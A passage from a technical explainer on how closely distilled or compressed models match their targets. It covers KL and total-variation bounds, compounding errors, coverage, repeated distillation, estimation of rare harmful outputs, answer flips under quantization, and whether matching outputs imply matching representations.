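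Foster and colleagues tested the theory on four tasks. They varied the length from 50 to 500 steps for a simulated walking figure and the Atari game BeamRider, and scaled the rewards so that the target's average stayed the same. The imitator's shortfall did not grow noticeably with length in either task, and it shrank slightly in BeamRider. It grew slightly with length in a simple driving task, and more clearly when a small language model had to close brackets in the right order.

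They attribute the last result to the task itself, since longer bracket problems seem to require a more complicated network. The size of the target network's weights grew with length, which fits this explanation. In all four tasks, the target was a neural network and the imitator had the same architecture, so the target was always among the candidates.

When the target is a person, or a teacher much larger than its student, we can't assume that any candidate model matches it exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that even if some candidate is within a squared Hellinger distance of ε² of the target, minimizing log loss can select one whose squared distance is on the order of ε²T, where T is the length of the answer in tokens. If the best candidate's squared distance is 0.001, the selected one can be a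 poor copy over answers of several hundred tokens.

A different method would avoid this growth in principle, but it takes too much computation to use in practice. In the worst case, any method that adds up a separate loss for each token loses a factor of at least order T. So the length-free guarantee is good evidence that errors don't have to compound, but it doesn't cover a small student of a large teacher.

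Errors in the demonstrations can also invalidate the guarantee. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) models an expert whose feedback is noisy. Once the noise rate exceeds roughly 1/T, where T is the length, learning from recorded demonstrations can become exponentially harder as T grows. The paper presents this as a reason to prefer on-policy distillation.

### Continuous actions

Text is made of discrete tokens, but a car's steering angle can take any value in a range. If the target steers at exactly 3 degrees and the imitator at exactly 3.001, the total variation distance between their actions is 1. The Hellinger distance is then also at its maximum, so a guarantee that requires it to be small doesn't apply, even though the imitator is almost right.

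Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can grow exponentially in this setting. Their targets are smooth and deterministic, and control stable systems, in which the effect of a small push dies away. Even so, on some tasks an imitator can match the target closely on the target's own path, but any smooth, deterministic imitator does far worse when it runs by itself. Over T steps, its error grows at least in proportion to 1.05ᵀ, a factor of about 17,000 for 200 steps, unless it reaches a fixed ceiling first.

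The demonstrations don't show how the system responds away from the target's path. The slides for a talk, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning (when the action space is continuous)*, include a simpler case. Suppose each step multiplies a deviation by either 1.5 or −1.5 and then adds the imitator's action. The target never deviates, so its demonstrations don't show which sign is right. An imitator that responds with k times the deviation multiplies it by k + 1.5 or k − 1.5, and for any fixed k, at least one of these factors has a magnitude of 1.5 or more. An imitator that alternates between k = 1.5 and k = −1.5 removes the deviation within two steps, whichever sign is right.

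This helps explain why robotics developers often use imitators that commit to several actions at once, or that choose at random between quite different actions. The theorem need not apply to such imitators, or to ordinary ones if the demonstrations are spread widely enough. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that committing to several actions helps partly because the imitator predicts them from past states. An imitator that acted at every step, but on delayed information, reduced compounding error just as much.

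Rounding actions to a finite set of values makes log loss usable again. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that the effect of the rounding grows only polynomially with length if the system is stable and the policy meets a smoothness condition.

### Coverage of the target's answers

For long texts, the KL is usually too large for the bounds on total variation to say anything useful. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure that can stay informative. Their coverage profile is the share of the target's answers that are at least N times as likely under the target as under the imitator:

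Cov_N = probability under P that P(y|x) / Q(y|x) ≥ N.

Forward KL is the mean of the log ratio, while the coverage profile describes its upper tail. Low values of both are good. The tail matters when developers draw N answers from the imitator and keep the best one, because the imitator then needs only one good answer among the N.

A small KL does limit the coverage profile:

Cov_N ≤ D(P||Q) / (ln N − 1 + 1/N) ≤ D(P||Q) / ln(N/e), for N above e.

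The proof uses the ratio r = P/Q. The quantity ln r − 1 + 1/r is never negative, by the same fact about logarithms that proves Gibbs' inequality. Its average over the target's answers is at most the KL, because the average of 1/r is at most 1. The quantity increases with r above r = 1, so it is at least ln N − 1 + 1/N for every answer with a ratio of N or more.

At a KL of 2 nats, where total variation could be as high as 0.93, at most 34 per cent of the target's answers can be 1,000 or more times less likely under the imitator. To bring that limit down to 5 per cent, the factor N would have to rise from 1,000 to about 6 × 10¹⁷. The number of attempts the bound requires grows exponentially with the KL, which generally grows with length.

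Actual coverage can be far better than the bound. Chen and colleagues give a family of simple language models where, with probability at least 1/4, the KL after training on n examples is at least T/(4n). For models of this kind, the corresponding limit on the coverage profile grows only with the logarithm of length. The Welsh example shows how KL can grow with length while coverage stays the same. Doubling the length of a Welsh answer doubles its log ratio, but it still counts as one answer that the imitator fails to cover.

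They saw the same thing when they trained transformers to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. In 94 per cent of the graphs, only one path was valid. In 5 per cent, half the layers had a fork, and the target chose a branch by a rule too hard for the model to learn from the data. In the other 1 per cent, the target chose at random among 16 paths. By the end of training, the KL was proportional to the number of layers, but the coverage profile was about the same for all three.

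If the model guesses at each fork in the difficult graphs, the log ratio is 2.8 nats with 8 layers and 8.3 nats with 24. In both cases, those graphs add 5 percentage points to the coverage profile at N = 10.

#### When a lower KL means worse coverage

In another experiment, each graph had four valid paths. The target chose one by a certain rule in 90 per cent of graphs and by the opposite rule in the other 10 per cent, and the model couldn't learn to distinguish the two kinds of graph. The KL fell throughout fine-tuning, but the coverage profile improved at first and then got worse, as the model moved probability from the rare rule to the common one.

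A simplified calculation with only those two paths shows why:

| Probability of common-rule path | Probability of rare-rule path | KL (nats) | Coverage profile at N = 5 | Success within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 10% | 94% |

The second model has less than half the KL, but it finds the target's path within five attempts only 41 per cent of the time on the rare kind of graph. Developers who choose the version with the lowest loss would get the worse one for this use. In the experiment, coverage predicted success better than KL did when the number of attempts was large.

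Good coverage doesn't prevent an imitator from adding behaviour the target lacks. An imitator that copies the target half the time and writes harmful nonsense the other half still gives each of the target's answers at least half the probability the target gives it. Coverage is useful only if a person or a test can reliably pick out the good answers.

### Many calls to the same imitator

The chain rule also applies across calls. Suppose a person in iterated amplification uses 1,000 replies from the imitator, and each reply has a forward KL of 0.00001 nats. The total is 0.01 nats, so the total variation distance between the final answers is at most about 0.07. The person's own steps add no divergence, by the data-processing inequality.

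The developers add the KLs first and then convert the sum to total variation. If they converted first, Pinsker's inequality would limit the total variation of each call to 0.0022, and the 1,000 limits would add up to 2.2, which guarantees nothing because total variation never exceeds 1.

The tree of questions described earlier, with five subquestions at each of six levels, has 19,530 questions below the top. If the divergence is 0.00001 nats per reply, the total is 0.2 nats, which gives a limit of 0.31. To keep the limit at 0.1, the developers would need to reduce the divergence to about a millionth of a nat per reply.

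These sums are valid only if the developers measured the divergence on the queries that such a tree produces when the target answers every call. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives a conversion factor for other cases. Each kind of subquestion has a ratio, which is the expected number of times it comes up divided by its share of the test queries. The factor is the largest of these ratios, and the total error is at most the factor times the average error on the test. If the 1,000 calls have the same mix as the test, the factor is 1,000. If one kind makes up 1 per cent of the test but 20 per cent of the calls, the factor is at least 20,000.

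An error that looks harmless in each call can also matter a great deal over many calls. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) raised this problem in a discussion with Christiano about replacing a person with predictions of what that person would say. If the person would make an important remark at least once in 100 rounds, it may be reasonable each time to predict that the remark won't come up in the next round, but leaving it out of all 100 could be catastrophic.

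Suppose the person makes the remark in 1 per cent of rounds and the imitator in 0.01 per cent. Their probabilities differ by less than one percentage point per round, and the KL per round is 0.036 nats. Over 100 independent rounds, the person makes the remark at least once with probability 63 per cent, and the imitator with probability 1 per cent. Developers who looked at one round at a time might accept the error, but the KLs add up to 3.6 nats over the 100 rounds, which is too large to guarantee that the two behave similarly.

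### Copies of copies

Repeated distillation is different because each new model's target is the model before it. The KL from the original to the latest copy can be much larger than the sum of the KLs between successive models, because KL doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

Suppose a doctor gives an urgent warning in 1 per cent of replies, a first copy gives it in 0.1 per cent, and a copy of that copy gives it in one reply in a billion. The KL from the doctor to the first copy is 0.014 nats, and from the first copy to the second it is 0.013. But the KL from the doctor to the second copy is 0.151, more than five times the sum of the two. The second step's KL is small because it is averaged over the first copy's replies, few of which contain the warning. With other rates, both steps can be arbitrarily small while the overall KL is arbitrarily large.

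Total variation does satisfy the triangle inequality, since the change in any event's probability over two steps is at most the sum of the two changes. Developers can therefore convert each generation's KL to total variation and add the results. The resulting bound grows much faster than the one from adding KLs over calls. At 0.0002 nats each, 100 calls limit total variation to 0.1, while 100 generations limit it only to 1, which guarantees nothing because total variation never exceeds 1.

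The faster growth occurs when the errors are all in the same direction. Suppose a target answers "yes" half the time, and each generation raises that rate by one percentage point. Each step has a KL of about 0.0002 nats. After ten generations the rate is 60 per cent, and the KL from the original is 0.0204 nats, about 100 times that of a single step. Errors in random directions would partly cancel.

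In iterated amplification, each round also multiplies the error it inherits. Suppose the person makes five calls to the current model, which is within a total variation distance e of an ideal one on every query. The amplified system can then be off by up to 5e. If distillation adds another 0.001 each time, the limits for successive rounds are 0.001, 0.006, 0.031, 0.156 and 0.781, and the sixth is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. These limits assume the worst case, in which nobody catches a mistake. A person who notices that two replies contradict each other can remove some of the error before the next model learns it.

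Developers can avoid the problem by comparing the latest copy directly with the original, if the original is still available. For a distilled model, that may only require keeping the old weights. For amplification, the original would be the full tree of people, which is far too large to run on more than a few queries.

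## Does a small average say anything about a single query?

A small average divergence limits how many queries the imitator can handle badly, but it doesn't guarantee that the imitator handles any particular query well.

Write ρ(x) for the probability of query x under the test distribution, and D(x) for the forward KL between the target's answers and the imitator's on that query. The developers measure

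average D = Σ ρ(x) D(x).

D(x) is never negative. If a fraction f of queries have a divergence of at least t, those queries alone add at least f × t to the average, so

f ≤ (average D) / t.

By Markov's inequality, an average of 0.001 nats allows at most 1 query in 1,000 to be off by 1 nat or more, and at most 1 in 10,000 to be off by 10 nats or more. If the target always gives the same answer to a query, an imitator that is off by 1 nat gives that answer 37 per cent of the time, and one that is off by 10 nats gives it about once in 22,000 attempts. An imitator that is perfect on all other queries can reach either limit exactly, so no tighter bound holds without further assumptions.

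A query with zero probability in the test distribution adds nothing to the average, however large its divergence. For example, if all the test questions were written before a drug came on the market, we can't infer anything from the average about the imitator's answers on that drug.

### When the queries change

Suppose no query is more than C times as common in deployment as in the test. Each term in the sum then grows by a factor of at most C, and so does the average. If C = 100, a measured average of 0.001 nats guarantees only that the average in deployment is at most 0.1 nats, and Pinsker's bound on total variation rises from 0.02 to 0.22.

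The worst case can arise with ordinary queries. Suppose 1 test query in 1,000 is about drug interactions, and the imitator's divergence from the target is 1 nat on those queries and zero on the rest. Its average divergence on the test is 0.001 nats. In a hospital where 1 query in 10 is about drug interactions, the average is 0.1 nats.

C also grows when someone selects the queries. Suppose a person draws 1,000 queries from the test distribution and submits the one that looks hardest. They can submit query x only if it was among the draws, and the probability of that is at most 1,000 × ρ(x). So C is at most 1,000, and the upper bound on the average rises from 0.001 nats to 1 nat.

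An adversary who writes the query directly has no such limit. At Shannon's estimate of 1 bit per character, a typical 50-word query has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰, so C would have to be about 10⁹⁰ to cover someone who always sends that query. If the test distribution could never produce the query, no finite C exists. The same applies to automated searches for unusual cases, such as a program that keeps rewriting a question until the answer changes. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safety training, as an example of a shift that makes very rare inputs common.

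### What a clean test shows

Suppose the developers test 3,000 queries and find no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of finding none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. They can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. In general, n queries without a failure give a limit of about 3/n. At a million queries a day, a rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean 1,000 failures daily. The developers would need 3 million queries without a failure to bring the limit down to one in a million. Wu and Hilton point out that one can't tell from a sample with no failures whether the probability of failure is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

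Asking each query only once also doesn't show how risky each one is. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests drew at least one harmful answer.

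An automated judge graded those answers. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would cause 63 per cent of the requests to be flagged. The real error rate was probably much lower, since the same judge flagged only 17.9 per cent of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B.

#### Averages that look settled too early

A measured average can be misleading when a few queries carry much of the divergence. Log ratios add up over the tokens of an answer, so a long answer can be off by hundreds of nats. Suppose the queries on which the imitator errs fall into six kinds:

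| Share of queries | Divergence (nats) | Contribution to the average | Expected number in a test of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 300 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

The true average is 0.006 nats. About 72 per cent of tests contain none of the last three kinds of query and give an average of around 0.003. The standard error calculated from such a test is about 0.0006, which puts the true average five standard errors above the result, so the developers would think they had ruled it out. A test that includes one of the 100-nat queries would give about 0.036, and the developers might discard that query as an outlier.

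### How closely real students match their teachers

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton and colleagues often gave the student the same architecture as its teacher, so that a perfect copy was possible. With small networks that classify handwritten digits, the teacher was trained on only 200 images and the student on up to several hundred thousand, and the two eventually chose the same digit on more than 99 per cent of test images. With larger networks that classify small photographs into 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80 per cent, even with 50,000 extra synthetic images. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, the best of many ways of varying the training images gave 86 per cent agreement.

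The main obstacle was the training process. A smaller image classifier agreed with its teacher on only 79 per cent of its training images after the usual 300 passes through the data, and on 83 per cent after 5,000. Agreement came close to 100 per cent only when its starting weights were at least three-eighths of the way from random values to the teacher's.

These students never reached a small average divergence. The smaller photograph network had an average divergence of 0.84 nats on test images, with 77 per cent agreement. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a small average can be hard to reach even when an exact copy exists, but they don't show how often a student with a small average still has a large divergence on some queries.

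Language models can agree with their teachers more often on easy tasks. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* reports that small Qwen students gave the same final answer as a 14-billion-parameter teacher on 89.1 per cent of one set of arithmetic problems and 94.5 per cent of another, MultiArith. On MultiArith, students that agreed more with their teachers tended to be less accurate (rank correlation −0.63).

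Distillation can greatly improve a student's accuracy, but the gain need not mean that the student copies its teacher more closely. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on a tenth of a data set. Students that learned from a teacher's probabilities reached about 61 per cent accuracy, compared with 35 per cent for students that learned from the correct labels alone. Distillation also helped language models most when data was scarce. In their review of earlier work, however, they note that students often agree with their teachers less than people expect.

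### Answers that flip while accuracy stays the same

Compressed models are closer to their originals than most distilled students are to their teachers. Developers compress a model by quantization, which stores its weights with fewer bits, or by removing some of its parts. They usually check the result by measuring its accuracy on standard tests.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared six kinds of quantized model with their originals on seven tests. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6 per cent of answers flipped from right to wrong or wrong to right.

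The flips nearly cancel because models are less sure of their wrong answers. Dutta and colleagues measured the gap in probability between a model's best and second-best options, and found that answers with a small gap were more likely to be wrong and more likely to change. One 4-bit version of Llama2-70b changed 5.0 per cent of the original's right answers and 13.2 per cent of its wrong ones. If the original had answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, the 4-bit version would get 30 of those wrong and change 53 of the 400 wrong answers. If half of those 53 became right, accuracy would fall by less than half a percentage point, although about 56 answers would have switched between right and wrong.

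KL reflects flips that accuracy misses. Across the compressed models, its rank correlation with the number of flips was 0.98 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. But the number of flips a given KL implies depends on how the divergence is spread across tokens. An average of 0.01 nats per token could mean 0.01 nats at every token, or 1 nat at one token in 100 and zero elsewhere. A small shift in probabilities is roughly proportional to the square root of the KL, and the average square root is 0.1 in the even case and 0.01 in the concentrated one, so we should expect roughly ten times as many changed decisions when the divergence is spread evenly.

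Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, confirmed this on 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and counted how often their most likely next tokens differed. The rate of differences per unit of √KL varied fourfold between models and kinds of text, and was lowest on school mathematics problems, where a few tokens accounted for most of the divergence. The rate followed average total variation much more closely. It was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times for 95 per cent of the copies.

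Felicio also proved what an average total variation guarantees. Suppose the original's top token leads the runner-up by a margin of δ. For another token to overtake it, the leader's loss and the other token's gain must add up to at least δ, and neither can exceed the total variation at that position. So the total variation there must be at least δ/2. Markov's inequality then gives, for any h above 0,

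share of changed tokens ≤ (share of positions with a margin below h) + 2 × (average TV) / h.

If 5 per cent of positions have a margin below 0.2 and the average total variation is 0.01, up to 15 per cent of the tokens could change. At Felicio's typical ratio, about 1 per cent would change. Compression disturbs a model much as random noise does, and errors from random noise rarely fall where they would change the most decisions. An adversary who chooses the text could come closer to the 15 per cent limit.

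Even the KL divergence on a single query is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested 28 quantized versions of one model and 41 of another. Higher KL went with lower test scores across all versions, but not among the versions close to the original. For five of these, they also measured KL on each coding problem. It was only 8 to 22 per cent higher on problems that a version failed than on those it passed. They then compared pairs of versions on problems that only one of the two had solved. The version with the lower KL on a problem was the one that had solved it only 42 to 49 per cent of the time, slightly below chance.

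This is partly because a faithful copy reproduces the original's mistakes. KL measures how much the copy's answers differ from the original's, and a different answer can be a better one.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Researchers have developed methods to estimate failure rates far below 3/n. These methods estimate how often a model produces a given kind of output, so developers applying them to an imitator have to specify the failure first, for instance as a behaviour the target never shows.

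In importance sampling, the classic method, researchers draw inputs from a distribution q that makes failures more common than they are under the real distribution p. They then weight each failure by p(x)/q(x). If q makes every failing input 1,000 times as likely, each failure counts as 1/1,000 of a failure, so the weighted average is still correct.

Wu and Hilton tried this on transformers with one to four layers. They estimated how often a random input, with each token drawn independently, would make a certain token the model's top choice. They picked target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had established with about 4 billion samples. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling gave the best estimates.

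Importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton describe, for example, a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a particular output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. They therefore also tried a method that needs no failing input. It splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so that n inputs give n² artificial cases. This method assumes that the two parts are independent, and it was less accurate than importance sampling.

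Two years later, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found on the same tasks that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs, while the recombination method gave estimates that were too high. Their alternative breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a probability of one in a billion can be broken into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. This method had less bias than recombination, but it assumes that a simple fitted distribution describes the model's activations, and some of its estimates were far too low where that distribution fitted badly. Developers who worry much more about missing a failure than about a false alarm may still prefer recombination, because it overestimates.

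Angell and colleagues estimate the risk for one query at a time. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, sample answers from that version, and reweight them to match the original model's probabilities. This method matched ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per query, which is too few to confirm much smaller probabilities.

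The unsafe version must also produce the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the unsafe version rarely produces some of them, a few weights become enormous, and the estimate becomes erratic or collapses. The table of six kinds of query shows the same problem.

#### Forecasting the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. For each test query, they measure the probability p that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then take the ten queries with the highest p, fit a line relating the logarithm of a query's rank to −ln(−ln p), and extend it to queries too rare to appear in the test.

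To see what such a line implies, suppose −ln p halves with every tenfold increase in the number of queries:

| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

If the developers sampled one answer to each of 100 test queries, the results would look entirely safe, yet from the trend they would predict a serious problem at 100,000 queries.

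The forecasts of the riskiest query's probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the line stays straight beyond the test. It predicts how bad the worst of many queries will be, but not which query that is.

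### Assumptions that would cover a single query

An average can cover a single query if similar queries must have similar divergences. Suppose that rewording a query never reduces the divergence by more than half, and that a query and its rewordings together make up a share m of the test distribution. If the query has divergence D(x), the whole group adds at least m × D(x)/2 to the average, so

D(x) ≤ 2 × (average D) / m.

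If the average is 0.001 nats and a group makes up 1 per cent of the queries, no query in the group can be off by more than 0.2 nats. For a group that makes up one in a million queries, the limit is 2,000 nats, which is too large to be useful.

The assumption is also doubtful for language models. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings of a query, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The divergence between imitator and target could still stay small if the target's probabilities changed in the same way, but the developers would have to check that they do.

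Restricting the kind of model also helps. Suppose the answers are yes or no, and for both target and imitator the log-odds of "yes" are a weighted sum of the same k known features of the query. The difference between their log-odds is then also a weighted sum, g(x) = w·x, where x lists the features. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

g(x)² ≤ (xᵀ S⁻¹ x) × (average of g²),

where S is the average of x xᵀ over the test queries. The first factor averages exactly k over those queries and grows for a query unlike any of them. With ten features, an average squared difference of 0.002 and a query whose factor is 10, the log-odds can differ by at most 0.14. The guarantee extends to queries that never appeared in the test, as long as the test queries varied in every feature. Nothing comparable is known for a network with billions of parameters, and Stanton and colleagues showed that sharing an architecture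 doesn't by itself make a student match its teacher.

Developers can also train against the worst case instead of the average, by searching for the queries with the largest divergence and training on those. If the search always found the maximum divergence over some set of queries, a small maximum would mean that the divergence was small on every query in the set. In practice, the search finds only the queries its method is good at finding. Wu and Hilton note that training against one search method generally gives weak protection against others. If the list of queries is short and fixed, developers can check every item without a search.

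Checking each query at the time of use can give a guarantee for the queries that pass, rather than for all queries. By Felicio's argument, a copy must keep the original's top choice wherever the margin is more than twice the total variation, so a system could accept only queries with a wide enough margin and send the rest to the original. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) tests a check of this kind on compressed models that search for documents or classify inputs. Every search query that passed kept the original's top result. In classification, the result changed for some accepted inputs, but at less than a sixth of the rate the check was set to allow. The check needs an estimate of how far compression can move the results, and an adversary might find a query where that estimate is wrong.

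## Do matching outputs mean a matching internal mechanism?

An imitator could match its target's probabilities exactly on every query and still compute them differently. For example, one calculator might multiply with a stored table and another by long multiplication, and their answers would be identical. For language models, an exact match in outputs does determine the last layer up to a simple transformation, but a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee even that.

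### The last layer under an exact match

A layer's representation of a query is the list of numbers that the layer produces for it. In a model that ends in a softmax, the last such list is a vector f(x) with M coordinates. The model also has an output vector g(y) for each token y, and the token's logit is the inner product f(x)·g(y). For any two tokens y and y₀, the softmax's normalizing constant cancels, which leaves

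ln [Q(y|x) / Q(y₀|x)] = f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)].

Suppose a second model, with vectors f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities on every query. The left-hand side is then the same for both models, so

f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)] = f′(x)·[g′(y) − g′(y₀)].

Each choice of y and y₀ gives one linear equation. If we can find M linearly independent equations, we can solve them to get f(x) = A f′(x), where the matrix A is invertible and the same for every query. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved this result, which they call linear identifiability, in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. The two models must have the same number of coordinates in the last layer, but the rest of their architectures can be quite different.

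The diversity condition requires that M independent equations exist. This means the differences between output vectors must span the whole space, which takes at least M + 1 tokens. Language models usually have more than enough tokens. For example, the smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 coordinates in its last layer and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

*All or None* (2024) gives an example where the condition fails. Three tokens have the output vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), which differ only in the second coordinate. The first coordinate of f(x) therefore adds the same amount to all three logits, and the softmax cancels it. A second model can add any function of the query to that coordinate, such as a cosine wave, without changing any probability. The two representations are then not linearly related.

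When the condition holds, any quantity that is a linear function of one model's last-layer representation is also a linear function of the other's. Researchers often use such functions, called linear probes, to test whether a representation contains some piece of information, such as whether a statement is true.

But the same equations show that the last layer is just a linear function of the log-probabilities. So we learn little from the theorem about how the model computed them, and it doesn't cover any earlier layer. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were more closely related across models than three earlier layers were. These models don't have identical outputs, so this is only a rough check. It is still an open problem whether anything similar can be proved for earlier layers.

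### How a small KL can hide a different representation

Trained models almost never match exactly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that the KL between two models can be as small as we like while their last layers remain far from linearly related. Their construction works as follows:

1. Start with a model whose output vectors all have the same length ρ and point in different directions. Each query's representation lies closer in angle to the output vector of its most likely answer than to any other.
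2. Make a second model by permuting the output vectors, so that each answer gets a vector that belonged to another answer.
3. In the second model, move each query's representation to follow its most likely answer. It keeps its length and its angle to that answer's vector.
4. Lengthen all the output vectors in both models, and leave the representations of the queries where they are.

After step 3, both models give the same answers, but an answer's neighbours differ between the two models. For a suitable permutation, no linear map turns one model's representations into the other's. Step 4 then makes both models so confident that this difference adds almost nothing to the KL divergence.

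Suppose six answers have output vectors 60 degrees apart, and a picture of a truck has a representation of length 1 that points along the "truck" vector. In the first model, "automobile" is next to "truck", so its logit is ρ/2 lower. In the second, the permutation moves "automobile" two places away from "truck", so its logit is 3ρ/2 lower. The log ratio for "automobile" is therefore ρ.

With ρ = 18, the first model gives "automobile" a probability of about e⁻⁹, or 0.00012, and this answer contributes 0.00012 × 18 = 0.0022 nats to the KL. With ρ = 36, the log ratio doubles, but the contribution falls to about half a millionth of a nat, because the log ratio grows only in proportion to ρ while the probability it is multiplied by shrinks exponentially.

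Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of this kind and measured their linear similarity by the mean canonical correlation. This is the average correlation between linear combinations of each model's coordinates, chosen to correlate as strongly as possible. It is 1 if one representation is an invertible linear map of the other, and 0 if they are linearly unrelated.

| Length of output vectors, ρ | KL (nats) | Linear similarity |
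|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Pinsker's inequality puts the average total variation distance in the last row below 1 per cent. A reader could not tell the two models apart from a few answers, although their last layers have almost no linear relationship.

The same construction works for the training loss when each input in the data has only one label. Two models can then both have a cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero but very different representations. In language, more than one token can follow a given context, but often only a few are plausible, and the probabilities of the rest hardly affect the loss.

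The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but not how often training produces them. Nielsen and colleagues looked for the effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They limited the last layer to two dimensions so they could plot it. The cluster of trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one training run, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. The linear similarity of the two runs was 0.55, although their test losses were nearly the same, at 1.19 and 1.18.

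This pair illustrates the permutation but doesn't test the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1 nats. For a divergence that large, Pinsker's inequality only guarantees a total variation distance of at most about 0.75, so the outputs could differ a great deal too. Representing ten classes in two dimensions also forces some unrelated classes to be neighbours, which wouldn't happen in a layer with hundreds of coordinates.

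### A distance that does constrain the last layer

KL misses the permutation because it gives unlikely answers so little weight. A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), uses a distance that weights all answers equally. For each query, each model's logits are first shifted so that they average zero. The squared logit distance, d², is then the sum of the squared differences between the two models' logits, averaged over queries.

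In the three-answer example, the log ratios are 0.154, −0.405 and 0, and their unweighted average is −0.084. Subtracting that average from each log ratio, squaring the results and adding them gives d² = 0.167, while the KL is 0.027. In general, d² is at least twice the KL, so a small logit distance guarantees a small KL.

It also guarantees similar representations:

linear similarity ≥ 1 − d² / (Mμ),

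where M is the number of coordinates in the last layer and μ measures how much the first model's logits vary across queries in the direction where they vary least, out of the M directions available to them. If M is 10 and μ is 5, a squared logit distance of 1 guarantees a similarity of at least 0.98. Lengthening the output vectors in the permuted pair doesn't get around this bound, because it multiplies d² and μ by the same factor.

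KL also limits the logit distance if the models' probabilities can't get too close to zero. If neither model ever gives any answer a probability below some positive number τ, and τ is below 1/3, then

d² ≤ [4(ln τ)² / τ] × KL.

A similar but weaker bound holds if only one of the two models meets this condition.

The factor in front of the KL is very large for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the smallest probability can't exceed 1/50,000, so τ is at most 0.00002. Then (ln τ)² is at least about 117, and the factor is at least 4 × 117 / 0.00002, or about 23 million. The bound therefore guarantees a squared logit distance below 1 only if the KL is below about 43 billionths of a nat.

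Even this is optimistic, because τ reaches 0.00002 only if the model gives every token the same probability. If the least likely token has a probability of one in a billion, the factor is about 1.7 trillion. A better proof wouldn't help much, since Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on τ can't be improved by more than logarithmic terms.

Developers also can't use logit distance when the target is a person, because computing it requires the target's probability for every possible answer.

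#### Students trained on logits

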